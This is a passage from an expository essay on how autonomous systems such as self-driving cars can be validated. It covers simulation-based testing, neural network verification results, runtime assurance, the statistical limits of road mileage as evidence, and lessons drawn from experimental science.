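# Validating autonomous systems through simulation and testing: an empirical framework for assessing trustworthiness

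## What it means to validate an autonomous system

An autonomous system is one or more agents that pursue changing goals in an unpredictable environment without human intervention. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots and self-managing power grids. Validating such a system means gathering evidence, before anyone relies on it, that it does what its intended use requires. Joseph Sifakis and David Harel (2022) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that the only feasible way to validate a complete autonomous system is simulation and testing, which means running the system, or a model of it, and judging what happens.

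Sifakis, of the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, and Harel, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, conclude from this claim that if runs are the only evidence about the whole system, engineers need a sound theory of what runs can establish. They expect that theory to be "empirical and similar to those used for knowledge development in physical sciences", with allowance for the differences between the physical world and the virtual world of system models. They call for this framework in one short paragraph near the end of their paper but do not build it. The paper does give an account of autonomy and a design for a simulation set-up. Sifakis has since worked on other pieces, several of them with researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

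The claim applies only to the overall system. Sifakis and Harel still want engineers to prove what they can about the parts, for instance that a collision-avoidance system is correct under stated conditions. Two years earlier, in *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020) wrote that simulation, testing and proof must complement each other because none gives complete assurance, and that even the best methods of proof succeed only on single components or greatly simplified models. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) wrote that engineers must assess the behaviour of whole systems built on machine learning "primarily" by experiment, which is a slightly weaker claim than the earlier "only".

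Regulators have begun to ask for this kind of evidence. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers will have to conduct credible testing and present structured evidence that their driving systems pose no unreasonable risk (Xinhua, *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). A framework of the kind Sifakis and Harel want would explain what makes a test credible.

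### What makes a system autonomous

Sifakis and Harel treat a system as a set of agents and objects that share an environment. An object, such as a traffic light, has a state that can change but pursues no goal. An agent observes objects and acts on them, alone or with other agents. Autonomy comes from five functions inside the agent, which a single driving manoeuvre can illustrate.

*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) studies a car that reaches a main road at a yield sign. Another car is approaching on the main road and has priority. The autopilot must either wait or cross before the other car arrives, and it should cross only if it can still stop behind any vehicle standing just beyond the junction. Engineers call the car driven by the autopilot under test the *ego vehicle*.

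Perception, usually done by a neural network, identifies objects in the signals from cameras and other sensors, such as a yield sign or a car moving at a certain speed. Reflection combines these into a model of the surroundings, which the agent can use to predict where the other car will be in a few seconds. Goal management selects compatible goals from a predefined set. Avoiding a collision is always among them, but crossing the junction immediately may not be. Planning then works out the commands to the brakes, throttle and steering. Knowledge management stores the facts the other functions use, such as the layout of the junction or the top speed of a given type of car, and adds to them over time. In an earlier version of *Autonomics* by Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), the fifth function was instead self-adaptation, which adjusts goals and plans through learning. The cycle has to be short,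 perhaps a tenth of a second, because the car may need to brake at any moment. Reaching the destination can take hundreds of thousands of cycles.

A thermostat or a lift needs none of these functions. A thermostat switches the heating on or off by a fixed rule based on temperature. Its designer can write the correct response to every input in one line, so the device is easy to check. Nobody can do this for the yield sign, because the right response depends on the speed and distance of the other car, the shape of the junction, the weather, and any other conditions at the time.

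### Why a test can refute but not prove

Verification and testing can both supply evidence about a system. *Verification* means reasoning over a model of the system to prove that a property holds in every case the model covers. *Testing* means running the system on chosen inputs and judging the results. Validation has the broader aim of establishing whether the system meets people's needs, including needs that nobody wrote down. Harel and colleagues give the example of a factory vehicle or golf cart that repeats its path so precisely that it wears away the floor or the grass. Watching the vehicle revealed the problem, but a proof that it met its written requirements would not have, because no requirement mentioned such wear.

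The limits of testing follow from the logic of the properties that matter most. At the yield sign, Li and colleagues mark out a *critical zone* where the two routes cross, and they require that two vehicles never occupy it at the same time. This is a statement about all states of all possible runs. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, gives the general form. Let a test case *t* be the initial conditions and inputs, let *r* be the run that results, and let *P*(*t*, *r*) be true when the run is acceptable. Then the system satisfies the property if

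*P*(*t*, *r*) is true for **every** test case *t* and its corresponding run *r*.

One run with both cars in the critical zone proves this statement false, but even a thousand clean runs leave it undecided. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so there are infinitely many test cases and a finite campaign always leaves some untried. Sifakis notes that exhaustive testing of a system whose inner workings are hidden is possible only when the system has no memory and a finite set of inputs. Unlike an autopilot, a memoryless circuit with ten binary inputs meets these conditions, and an engineer can try all 1,024 input patterns.

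The asymmetry reverses when the question is whether any safe crossing exists from a given starting point, because a single safe crossing proves that one does. This helps in interpreting failed tests, since a failure counts against an autopilot only if the autopilot could have done better.

Verification can show that a property holds for all the behaviour a model describes, but the conclusion applies only to the model. If the model assumes dry tarmac, the proof does not rule out the car sliding into a junction on a wet day. Harel and colleagues recall a warning that the computer scientist Donald Knuth attached to some code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Engineers cannot verify an autopilot this way because they have no usable behavioural model of its neural networks. They must instead run the system and judge how strongly a set of runs without violations supports a property,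 which depends on how much relevant behaviour the runs explored.

### One component and a whole system

Much testing of artificial intelligence covers a single component, such as an image classifier that labels pictures as cats or dogs. Each test case is one picture, and a person can check whether the classifier's label is right. The label has no effect on the next picture.

A driving system differs on each of these points. In Sifakis's 2023 formulation, a test case gives the initial position, speed and destination of each vehicle, and the result is the sequence of positions they all pass through. The ego vehicle's actions change what its sensors register next, since another driver may brake when it edges forward. The verdict can be easier to automate than for the classifier, because a program can check whether two cars were in the same zone at the same moment, whereas "this is a cat" has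 no formal definition and needs a human judge. Choosing the test cases is harder, because there is no accepted method for drawing a sample of driving situations that represents real traffic.

Autonomous systems can also fail through their interactions, even when each works correctly on its own. Sifakis and Harel give the example of four cars that reach a four-way stop at the same time. Each strictly follows the right-of-way rule and waits for another, so none ever moves. Sifakis's 2026 paper cites a case in an American city where a fleet of robotaxis blocked an intersection for hours because each vehicle's own optimisation contributed to a jam that no single vehicle could clear.

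Li and colleagues argue that traffic rules divide up the road, so that if each vehicle drives safely within the space its rights give it, the whole system is safe, and engineers can concentrate on testing one vehicle in many contexts. This is compatible with the apparently opposite position above, and Sifakis has put his name to both. The argument from traffic rights covers collisions, provided that everyone respects the rules, while the deadlock at the four-way stop and the robotaxi jam are failures to make progress. Such failures can still cause harm, for example when a jam holds up an ambulance. Evidence about individual vehicles can therefore support much of the case for safety but little of the case that a fleet will work. How far this reasoning extends to other machines is unclear. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for systems that act through physical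 bodies, lists as an open problem when guarantees about components support claims about the integrated system.

Testing only the whole system is also insufficient, because engineers may not learn why it passed. Harel and colleagues imagine a delivery vehicle approaching two posts with a gap barely wider than the vehicle. It drives between them and passes the test, but the engineers cannot tell whether it passed for the right reason unless they also check how its perception function classified the posts.

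### Which properties, and under which conditions

Sifakis and Harel call a system trustworthy if it behaves as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, misuse, attacks, disturbances and unpredictable events. That is far more than correct operation on a good day. To test for it, engineers have to break it into properties that they can observe:

- A *safety property* rules out bad states. The rule about the critical zone is one.
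- A *security property* requires the system to withstand attacks on its data, privacy or availability.
- A *performance property* concerns how well the system delivers its service and what resources it uses. Sifakis's 2026 paper speaks more broadly of progress properties, which include whether the system does its job at all.

A car that never leaves the yield sign is useless, but it satisfies every safety rule about the junction and would score well on a test that measures only collisions.

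In the 2026 paper, Sifakis also extends trustworthiness to what he calls cognitive properties. If a car runs a red light, its path shows that it broke the rule, but not whether the autopilot lacked the rule or represented it and gave priority to another goal. Sifakis argues that judging this requires access to the agent's knowledge and reasoning, which current systems generally do not expose. Tests of inputs and outputs can therefore assess only the behavioural part of trustworthiness, and they do this best where engineers can define a violation exactly.

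Every verdict also assumes an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which designers intend the system to work, such as road types, speeds, weather, time of day and traffic regulations. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) covers only nominal conditions, in which the car has no mechanical defects, the road has clear markings and no temporary construction sites, and all other road users obey the law. This restriction keeps the tests fair to the autopilot, but even a perfect result would not show how the system handles burst tyres, reckless drivers or hackers, all of which the 2022 definition of trustworthiness includes. Li and colleagues say that such conditions need separate techniques, such as deliberately injecting faults.

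### The simulator, the generator and the monitor

Sifakis and Harel propose a set-up of three programs connected in a loop. The *simulator* holds a map of the static environment, the current state of every agent and object, and a model of how each agent behaves. At the start of each short cycle, it sends each agent the information relevant to its neighbourhood. The agents compute their next moves, and the simulator combines these into a new overall state. The *scenario generator* steers the simulation towards situations worth examining, such as especially risky ones. During a run, the *monitor* checks the simulation against the required properties and sends its findings to the generator, which uses them to select what to try next.

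Terms vary between papers. Sifakis and Harel use "scenario" for the instructions given to the simulator. Li and colleagues call that input a "test case" and use "scenario" for the resulting sequence of states. They also call the monitor an "oracle", the usual software testing term for whatever decides whether a test passes or fails. Their usage is clearer because it distinguishes the tester's input from the system's behavior.

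Their experiments apply the loop to the yield sign. The speed limit on the main road is 80 km/h, so the approaching car covers about 22 metres per second. The critical zone takes up 24 metres of the ego vehicle's route. They calculate that Apollo, an open-source autopilot, needs 5.0 seconds to cover 20 metres from a standstill and 6.0 seconds to cover 30. A car that starts at the edge of the junction therefore needs between five and six seconds to clear it, and in that time the other car can travel between 111 and 133 metres. Apollo should wait if the other car is much closer than that, and can go if it is much farther away.

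The generator places the approaching car at distances up to 320 metres, at first in steps of 40 metres. For each placement, the oracle checks the recorded states to determine whether the ego vehicle waited or crossed, and whether it broke a rule, such as the ban on stopping inside the critical zone. Where the outcome switches from waiting to crossing between two neighbouring distances, the generator tries smaller steps in between to narrow down where the autopilot's decision changes.

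This arrangement can also be used for systems that are not vehicles. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) applies it to a decision-support agent whose simulated world contains casualties, landing zones and planned routes. Every action the agent takes becomes an event that changes this world, and the monitors read only the state of the world. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a scripted planner with a language model and left everything else unchanged.

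## Why proof and accumulated mileage are not enough

Sifakis and Harel argued that only simulation and testing can validate a whole autonomous system, because nobody has a complete model of the environment, neural networks are hard to verify formally, and the number of interacting agents has no fixed limit. Li and colleagues gave similar reasons for calling the verification of driving systems "virtually impossible". Some of these reasons have held up better than others. Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2022, and Sifakis has helped to prove a theorem that at first seems to be a counterexample. Without proof or simulation, a manufacturer could use its vehicles' clean driving record to show that they are safe from common accidents, but not from rare ones.

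### An environment without a complete model

Engineers of critical systems traditionally list what can go wrong and build a safeguard against each item. Sifakis and Harel doubt that this can work on public roads. They cite a US government typology of 37 failure cases for light vehicles, many of which arise from unforeseeable human or animal behaviour. They also cite a hazard analysis of automated driving that found 176 types of hazard. Nobody would think to list some cases, such as the autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

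A proof can do without a complete list of situations, though, if its assumptions are broad enough to cover whatever turns up. Suppose a bend hides part of the road. Designers can make the car behave as if a vehicle were just out of sight and approaching at the speed limit. A proof on that basis covers an empty road, a bus or a cyclist, but not a motorcyclist at twice the limit. Designers can therefore reason soundly about situations they never thought of, but they have to observe real traffic to find out how often it breaks their assumptions.

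### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

The claim that neural networks are hard to verify needs the most revision. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reported on eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reported on eleven teams, which entered thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

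A network's size limits formal proof less than it used to. One long-standing set of problems concerns 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first posed these problems, some attempts to solve them took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of a much larger network, VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

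*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that certified the next-token predictions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 40% of samples at one small disturbance size. The method uses a safety multiplier of 2 because a smaller one had let some false certificates through, so its guarantee rests partly on trial and error.

Most of these results fall far short of proving that a network is correct. They typically prove *local robustness*, which means that every input within a small distance of one correctly classified input gets the same label. In one set of problems, the networks recognise indoor objects, and the best tools proved for 93 of 100 problems that the label stays the same when the camera moves very slightly. The movement is something like a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a delivery robot's camera moves whenever the robot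 rolls over a crack in the pavement.

The problems closest to driving had the worst results. They test whether small pixel changes can make a network misread a German traffic sign. No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 problems, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36. In finding them, the tool worked as intended and showed that the networks are fragile.

Some architectures are still hard to verify. The competition's vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have fewer than 80,000 parameters because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. Even so, α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of the 200 problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the designers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, so these problems are a weak test of whether a tool reports false proofs. The organisers penalised ACT for ten wrong or unsupported answers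 on other problems. They hope eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a tool answers "proved".

Proofs about a network's whole range of behaviour exist where the inputs are a few physical quantities. One set of twelve problems concerns safety certificates for simple controllers with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all twelve, proving six certificates valid across the entire bounded state space and refuting the other six. Nobody can do the same for a network that takes camera images, because the set of all images that contain a pedestrian cannot be specified. Faster tools will not remove that difficulty, so for perception the lack of a specification now seems a more basic obstacle than the amount of computation required.

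Sifakis and Harel have a partial answer they call *relative verification*, in which engineers prove the conventional parts of the system correct on the assumption that the learned parts are correct too. They add that "correct", for a learned part, would presumably mean a statement about probabilities, so someone then has to measure those probabilities.

### Driving rules that are safe by construction

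The argument from unbounded numbers of agents is the most mathematical of the three. Verification methods that work for a fixed set of components do not work in general when the number of components can vary, because the problem becomes undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle every case. Sifakis and Harel infer that formal verification of the global properties of autonomous systems is not feasible, but undecidability does not support a conclusion that strong. Undecidability rules out a single procedure that works for all such systems. It does not rule out designing a particular system so that its properties can be proved.

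Bozga and Sifakis (2024) did exactly this in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They divide driving into three kinds of situation (open road, merging and crossing) and write a control policy for each. A policy starts with a cautious phase, in which the car can always stop before the obstacle, and moves to a progress phase only when a clearance condition holds. For a car crossing a main road at a yield sign, the condition is

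*V* · *T* + *B*(*V*) ≤ *d*

where *V* is the speed limit on the main road, *T* is the time the ego vehicle needs to clear the critical zone, *B*(*V*) is the distance the approaching car needs to brake to a halt from speed *V*, and *d* is that car's distance from the crossing. At 80 km/h, a car covers 133 metres in the six seconds or so that Apollo needs to cross. If it brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared, the rate that Bozga and Sifakis use in their examples, it needs a further 73 metres to stop. The ego vehicle may therefore go only if the other car is at least 206 metres away.

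The proof assigns each vehicle a *free space*, the stretch of its route in which it is currently allowed to move. Bozga and Sifakis show that if every vehicle can stop within its own free space, and the policies' clearance conditions hold, then no two free spaces overlap, and that the same is true one time step later. By induction, vehicles that start safely never collide or break the traffic rules in the model. The theorem holds for any number of vehicles, so the objection about unbounded numbers does not apply to this class of system.

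It also has a long list of conditions. Bozga and Sifakis call four of them mild:

- Stretches of ordinary road separate the junctions and merging points, so that a car deals with one at a time.
- The limit of a car's view never moves backwards, and a car at the entrance to a junction can see all of it.
- Speed limits never rise on the approach to a junction.
- The control cycle is short enough, which means at most 200 milliseconds in their example.

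The bigger assumptions in the set-up are that a separate module has already solved perception, that every vehicle follows the policies, and that the braking function *B* accurately describes the actual brakes on the actual road surface. The model also treats roads as lines and leaves steering to another component. Bozga and Sifakis say the next step is to implement the method and validate it in simulation.

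Safety does not guarantee progress either. The policy assumes that a car is approaching at the speed limit from the point where the view ends. A vehicle at a yield sign needs that car to be at least 206 metres away before it can cross, so if a hedge cuts the view of the main road to 150 metres, it never crosses. To rule out the deadlock at the four-way stop, Bozga and Sifakis also have to assume that no two vehicles stop at the same instant.

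### Runtime assurance and guaranteed safe AI

Bozga and Sifakis replace the learned driver with rules, whereas *runtime assurance* keeps the learned driver and puts trusted components around it. In Sifakis and Harel's version, a trusted monitor checks the output of an untrusted controller against a few essential properties. When the monitor detects a violation, a switch transfers control to a simpler trusted system that provides minimal service until the untrusted system has recovered. An older design called Simplex instead sends the system to a fail-safe state and shuts it down. If engineers can write the properties in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, existing techniques can generate the monitor automatically.

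This is attractive because the proof need not mention the neural network. It has to show that the monitor reacts to every dangerous departure in time, and that the fallback can keep the vehicle safe from that point on. How early the monitor must react depends on the car's stopping distance. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared stops in 28 metres, so a monitor that intervenes 30 metres before an obstacle is just early enough. On a slippery road that allows only 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 48 metres, and the same monitor intervenes far too late. The monitor must also detect the obstacle. If it relies on the same perception module as the controller, neither will react to a pedestrian whom the module misses.

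*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and co-authors including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, makes a more ambitious proposal. They want developers of high-stakes AI systems to supply a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A *verifier* then produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic. For the yield sign, it might be that the chance of a collision is below one in a billion per crossing.

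Suppose that, in that example, the world model assumes every approaching driver reacts within one second, while in real traffic a few take three. The bound is then wrong, but the certificate still passes every check. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is relative to the model, and they want the model to represent its own uncertainty. That helps, but evidence about real drivers still has to come from observing them. Vibecheck's second place suggests that proof tools are becoming easy to build. If so, the world model will be the harder part to supply.

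### How many clean miles count as evidence

A manufacturer might prefer to skip these assumptions and simply drive. The difficulty is how little a clean record says about rare events.

Suppose that a system fails at random at a constant rate of *p* per mile. The chance that it covers *n* miles without a failure is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the manufacturer needs a record so long that a system with rate *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving it. Setting e⁻ᵖⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

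*n* = ln 20 / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applied this reasoning to cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show a lower rate, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

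A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing the test, and a fleet would have to be more than four times safer to have an even chance. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. A record with no deaths gives only an upper limit on the death rate. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need four centuries to drive.

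The same formula requires fewer miles for more common events. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 and reported crashes at 190 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough for a claim about injuries, and 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough for a claim about crashes. Mileage is good evidence about ordinary collisions, and driverless fleets now drive enough miles to make such comparisons worthwhile.

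Aviation sets a far stricter target. Sifakis and Harel write that rigorous engineering achieves a confidence level of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour of flight for aeroplanes, and they doubt that autonomous systems will match it. Showing that rate from failure-free operation alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, and a thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years.

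Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about flight software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program that check one another. If the versions fail independently, their failure rates multiply, and the combined rate could meet the target. But establishing independence at such low rates requires a test about as long as the one this approach was meant to avoid.

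Runtime assurance has the same problem. Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and its monitor misses one in every 100,000 of those errors. If the two fail independently, the pair fails once in a billion hours. But if both rely on the same camera and low sun blinds it, so that the monitor misses one error in every 100, the pair fails once in a million hours.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different route, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a rational observer should expect after a clean record. If the observer starts with no view about the failure rate, the chance that a system with *t* failure-free hours behind it survives another *s* hours is

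*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After a million hours without failure, the chance of a second million without failure is therefore 50%. For 99% confidence in the next million hours, the observer first needs 99 million failure-free hours. An observer could start with a more favourable view, based on proofs, a good development process or experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining these sources helps, but not enough to reach the levels required for critical systems.

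All these calculations also assume that future operation will resemble the past. A clean record on empty motorways is weak evidence of how a vehicle will behave at yield signs. Sifakis and Harel make the same objection to counting simulated miles, because not all of them are equally effective. Engineers can do better by deliberately sampling dangerous situations and correcting for the oversampling, but the correction requires knowing how often those situations arise in real operation.

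### What a software update does to the evidence

The rate *p* applies to one version of the software. An update produces a new system with a new rate, and miles driven before the update support a claim about that rate only if someone can argue that the change did no harm. Sifakis and Harel point out that carmakers can alter critical software over the air, contrary to standard practice for critical systems.

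Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would cover about 22 million miles a year. If their manufacturer issued an update every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. Even with no deaths, one version's record alone would show only that its death rate is below about 164 per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate.

In practice, some of the old evidence still applies after an update, and how much depends on what changed. If engineers correct one speed limit in a map, they can argue convincingly that the car will drive as before everywhere else. If they retrain a neural network, any of its parameters may shift, so they cannot identify a part that stayed the same. An update can also fix one failure and introduce another, so a car that improves on average may still do worse at a particular junction.

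Updates can also invalidate proofs and simulated test results, but engineers can rerun the checks. A verifier can check a new network in minutes or hours, and a simulator can run each new version through the same thousand junctions, whereas nobody can redrive 275 million miles before every release. This is a strong practical argument for simulation, and it would hold even if road testing were cheap.

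### Which "only" survives

Sifakis and Harel claim that only simulation and testing can validate the whole system, but they still want proofs about its components. Li and colleagues go further and use proof to decide what to test. They cite the theorem of Bozga and Sifakis to justify testing an autopilot on a few types of situation instead of on whole journeys.

The theorem applies to autopilots built from particular policies, and Apollo is not one of them. An autopilot that carries hidden information from one junction to the next might pass every single-junction test and still fail on a route. Li and colleagues have a good reason to start with single junctions, but the theorem does not show that single-junction tests are enough for Apollo.

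Proof alone does not seem enough to validate a whole autonomous system. Safe-by-design driving, runtime assurance and guaranteed safe AI each give results that hold only under certain conditions, such as the cameras detecting pedestrians, the tyres gripping well enough in the rain and other drivers keeping to the speed limit. Engineers can narrow these conditions by making more cautious assumptions, but the car then waits longer at yield signs. Proof cannot remove the conditions, because it covers only the model.

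## What the physical sciences offer and where simulated worlds differ

Physicists also draw general conclusions from a finite number of observations, and they have had centuries to learn which practices make such conclusions reliable. Sifakis and Harel want engineers to adapt those practices to autonomous systems, but they do not explain how simulated worlds differ from the physical one. Some of the differences weaken simulated evidence, while others give engineers more control than they could have in any laboratory.

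### What engineers can borrow

A scientific hypothesis has to be specific enough for an observation to contradict it. "Apollo is a safe autopilot" is too vague, whereas "On a dry road, Apollo never stops inside the critical zone of a yield-sign junction" would be refuted by one recorded stop there. Sifakis describes claims that a system has some property as "just technically irrelevant chatter" when they come without criteria for testing them.

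Controlled variation means changing one factor and holding the rest fixed. If an engineer moves only the approaching car, any change in the autopilot's decision must come from that car's distance. On a public road, the light, the weather and the traffic all change together, so it is hard to tell which of them changed the decision.

Measurements need a margin of error. If three runs in 100 fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 1% to 8.5%. Physicists distinguish this statistical error from systematic error, such as a thermometer always reading two degrees high. More runs shrink only the statistical error. Because simulated runs are inexpensive to repeat, a simulated result can easily combine a tiny statistical error with a large, unknown systematic error, for example if the simulated tyres grip too well.

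Replication means someone else getting a similar result with their own equipment. Running the same program twice on the same inputs hardly counts, since the second run usually repeats any mistake in the first. A better replication uses another team's simulator, or a fresh set of test cases that explores as much relevant behaviour as the old set. Sifakis formally requires such sets to produce similar scores.

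Agreement between independent methods is even stronger evidence. In 1913 the French physicist Jean Perrin listed thirteen ways to estimate the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, using phenomena as different as the blue of the sky and the jiggling of particles in water. They gave roughly the same number, which would have been a strange coincidence if molecules did not exist. The argument works because the methods have different sources of error, so a shared error is unlikely to explain the agreement, as it could if all thirteen estimates came from the same faulty instrument.

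### Severe tests

A careful, replicated result is still weak evidence if the test was too easy. The philosopher Deborah Mayo made this idea precise in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). On Mayo's account, a hypothesis passes a *severe* test if the results agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false.

Suppose an autopilot has a defect that makes it cross at the yield sign whenever the approaching car is more than 100 metres away. The car covers 133 metres in the six seconds that a crossing can take, so the defect is dangerous when the car is between 100 and 133 metres away. The defective autopilot crosses safely when the car is at 300 metres and waits when it is at 50 metres, as a good autopilot would. Passing tests at those two distances is therefore no evidence that an autopilot lacks this defect.

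If engineers pick distances at random up to 320 metres, each test has about a 10% chance of landing in the dangerous range, and they need 28 tests for a 95% chance of finding the defect. A single test at 110 metres would find it. However, that test is severe only for this kind of error and doesn't show whether the autopilot recognises a motorcycle.

A count of simulated miles proves little about safety because it doesn't measure how severe the tests were. On straight, empty roads, a dangerous autopilot would probably drive as well as a safe one.

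### Six systems and the evidence for each

In 2023, Sifakis compared six systems by the kind of evidence that testing can give about them.

| System | Property | How testers choose cases | Who or what judges | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | Newton's theory | Coverage criteria based on a model | Measurements | Conclusive and objective |
| Flight controller | Safety properties | Coverage criteria based on a model | Automated analysis of runs | Conclusive and objective |
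| Human population | Response to a treatment, such as a vaccine | Statistical design of clinical trials | Experts who analyse clinical data | Statistical and statistically reproducible |
| Image classifier | Correct label, cat or dog | No established method | A person with clear criteria | Statistical, with a question mark |
| Simulated self-driving system | Formal properties, such as traffic rules | No established method | Automated analysis of runs | Statistical, with a question mark |
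| ChatGPT | Relation between questions and answers | No established method | A person with subjective criteria | No objective evidence |

In Sifakis's paper, evidence counts as "conclusive" where a mathematical model lets testers reason about cases they have not run. That word is too strong even for the solar system. Newton's theory had survived more than a century and a half of measurement when Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than the theory allows. Einstein's general relativity explained the difference in 1915. The word is also hard to reconcile with Sifakis's statement, in the same paper, that testing can only falsify safety properties. A safer claim is that a good model lets a few tests support conclusions about many untested cases, as long as the model holds.

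Vaccine researchers can draw a fair sample without a detailed model of how each body will respond, because they can divide the population into groups, such as age bands, and find out how large each group is. Nobody has comparable data on driving situations, which is why Sifakis put question marks against self-driving. But driving results are easier to judge, because a program can check a traffic rule exactly, while clinical data need expert interpretation. Much of Sifakis's later work with Li and colleagues aims to provide the missing method for choosing test cases.

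Sifakis gives two reasons for the verdict on ChatGPT. Nobody has specified precisely what makes an answer to an open question correct, and nobody has good criteria for choosing a representative sample of natural language. He makes an exception for parts of language with a rigorously defined meaning. The verdict therefore applies better to open conversation than to a language model that writes a proof for a proof checker or acts in a simulated world whose state a monitor can read.

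### Laws, revisions and reactions

A physical experiment obeys the laws of nature whether or not anybody knows them, whereas a car in a simulator accelerates and skids as the simulator's designers decided. Sifakis and Harel therefore require simulated models to respect basic properties of time and space, which physicists can take for granted in a laboratory. For example, if two runs lead from the same starting configuration to the same final one, their travel times and distances must be comparable. They add that many industrial simulators run on game platforms, whose developers put realistic appearance ahead of a well-defined system state.

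Astronomers can combine observations made centuries apart because the planets still follow the same laws, whereas evidence about an autopilot starts to go out of date with the next software update. But engineers, unlike astronomers, can redesign what they study to make it easier to test. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) argues that designers should do this more often.

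Observing a planet also does not change its motion, whereas a driver may brake when the ego vehicle edges forward. A simulated driver does so only if someone has built in that reaction. Vaccine researchers often do not tell participants whether they received the vaccine, so that this knowledge does not affect their behaviour, but researchers cannot hide an empty driver's seat from other drivers. Over time, those drivers may learn that the car always gives way and start cutting in front of it, which a simulator based on last year's traffic would miss.

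The great strength of a simulation is that engineers can control it. They can pause a run a second before a collision, lower one car's speed by 5 km/h and continue. The simulator can record the exact position of every vehicle, and nobody gets hurt. This control is limited when other vehicles follow their own driving policies. Sifakis and Harel point out that a scenario generator cannot simply make a car accelerate if its collision-avoidance policy would make it brake.

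### Why software results do not fill the gaps between tests

If a beam bends by two millimetres under one load and by four under twice that load, an engineer can be fairly sure that it will bend by about three under a load halfway between. Software does not allow this kind of inference, as David Parnas argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

Traditional engineering deals mostly with systems described by continuous functions. Parnas wrote that such a system "can contain no hidden surprises", because small changes in inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in outputs. Software has a huge number of discrete states, and the functions that describe it are not continuous. Parnas called this a fundamental difference "that will not disappear with improved technology".

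Passing two tests therefore does not show that a system would pass the cases between them. At the yield sign, the generator tests distances 40 metres apart and adds tests between two of them only if the autopilot's decision changes. Suppose that when a car is between 85 and 95 metres away, the autopilot switches from one sensor to another, briefly loses track of the car and pulls out. It waits correctly in the tests at 80 and 120 metres, so the generator detects no change and does not test the autopilot at 90.

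Most neural networks do compute continuous functions, but these can be so steep that they are effectively discontinuous. Sifakis cites adversarial examples, in which a change too small for a human to notice makes a classifier give the wrong label. Ordinary software then often turns the network's output into a yes-or-no decision, which adds an actual discontinuity. Proofs of local robustness guarantee that the label will not change, but only within a small neighbourhood of one input.

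Engineers can also restore it by analysing the program. Parnas describes hybrid systems that behave continuously within each of a few separate operating states, so engineers can identify the states and apply ordinary mathematics within them. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013) combined testing with an analysis that shows a function to be *monotonic*, meaning that its output never reverses direction as its input increases. Suppose analysis shows that a controller never brakes more gently when an obstacle is closer. If the controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared for an obstacle 30 metres away and at 7 for one 20 metres away, it must brake at between 5 and 7 for every distance in between. The two tests cover the whole range only because the analysis of the code rules out reversals between them.

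### Is a simulation an experiment?

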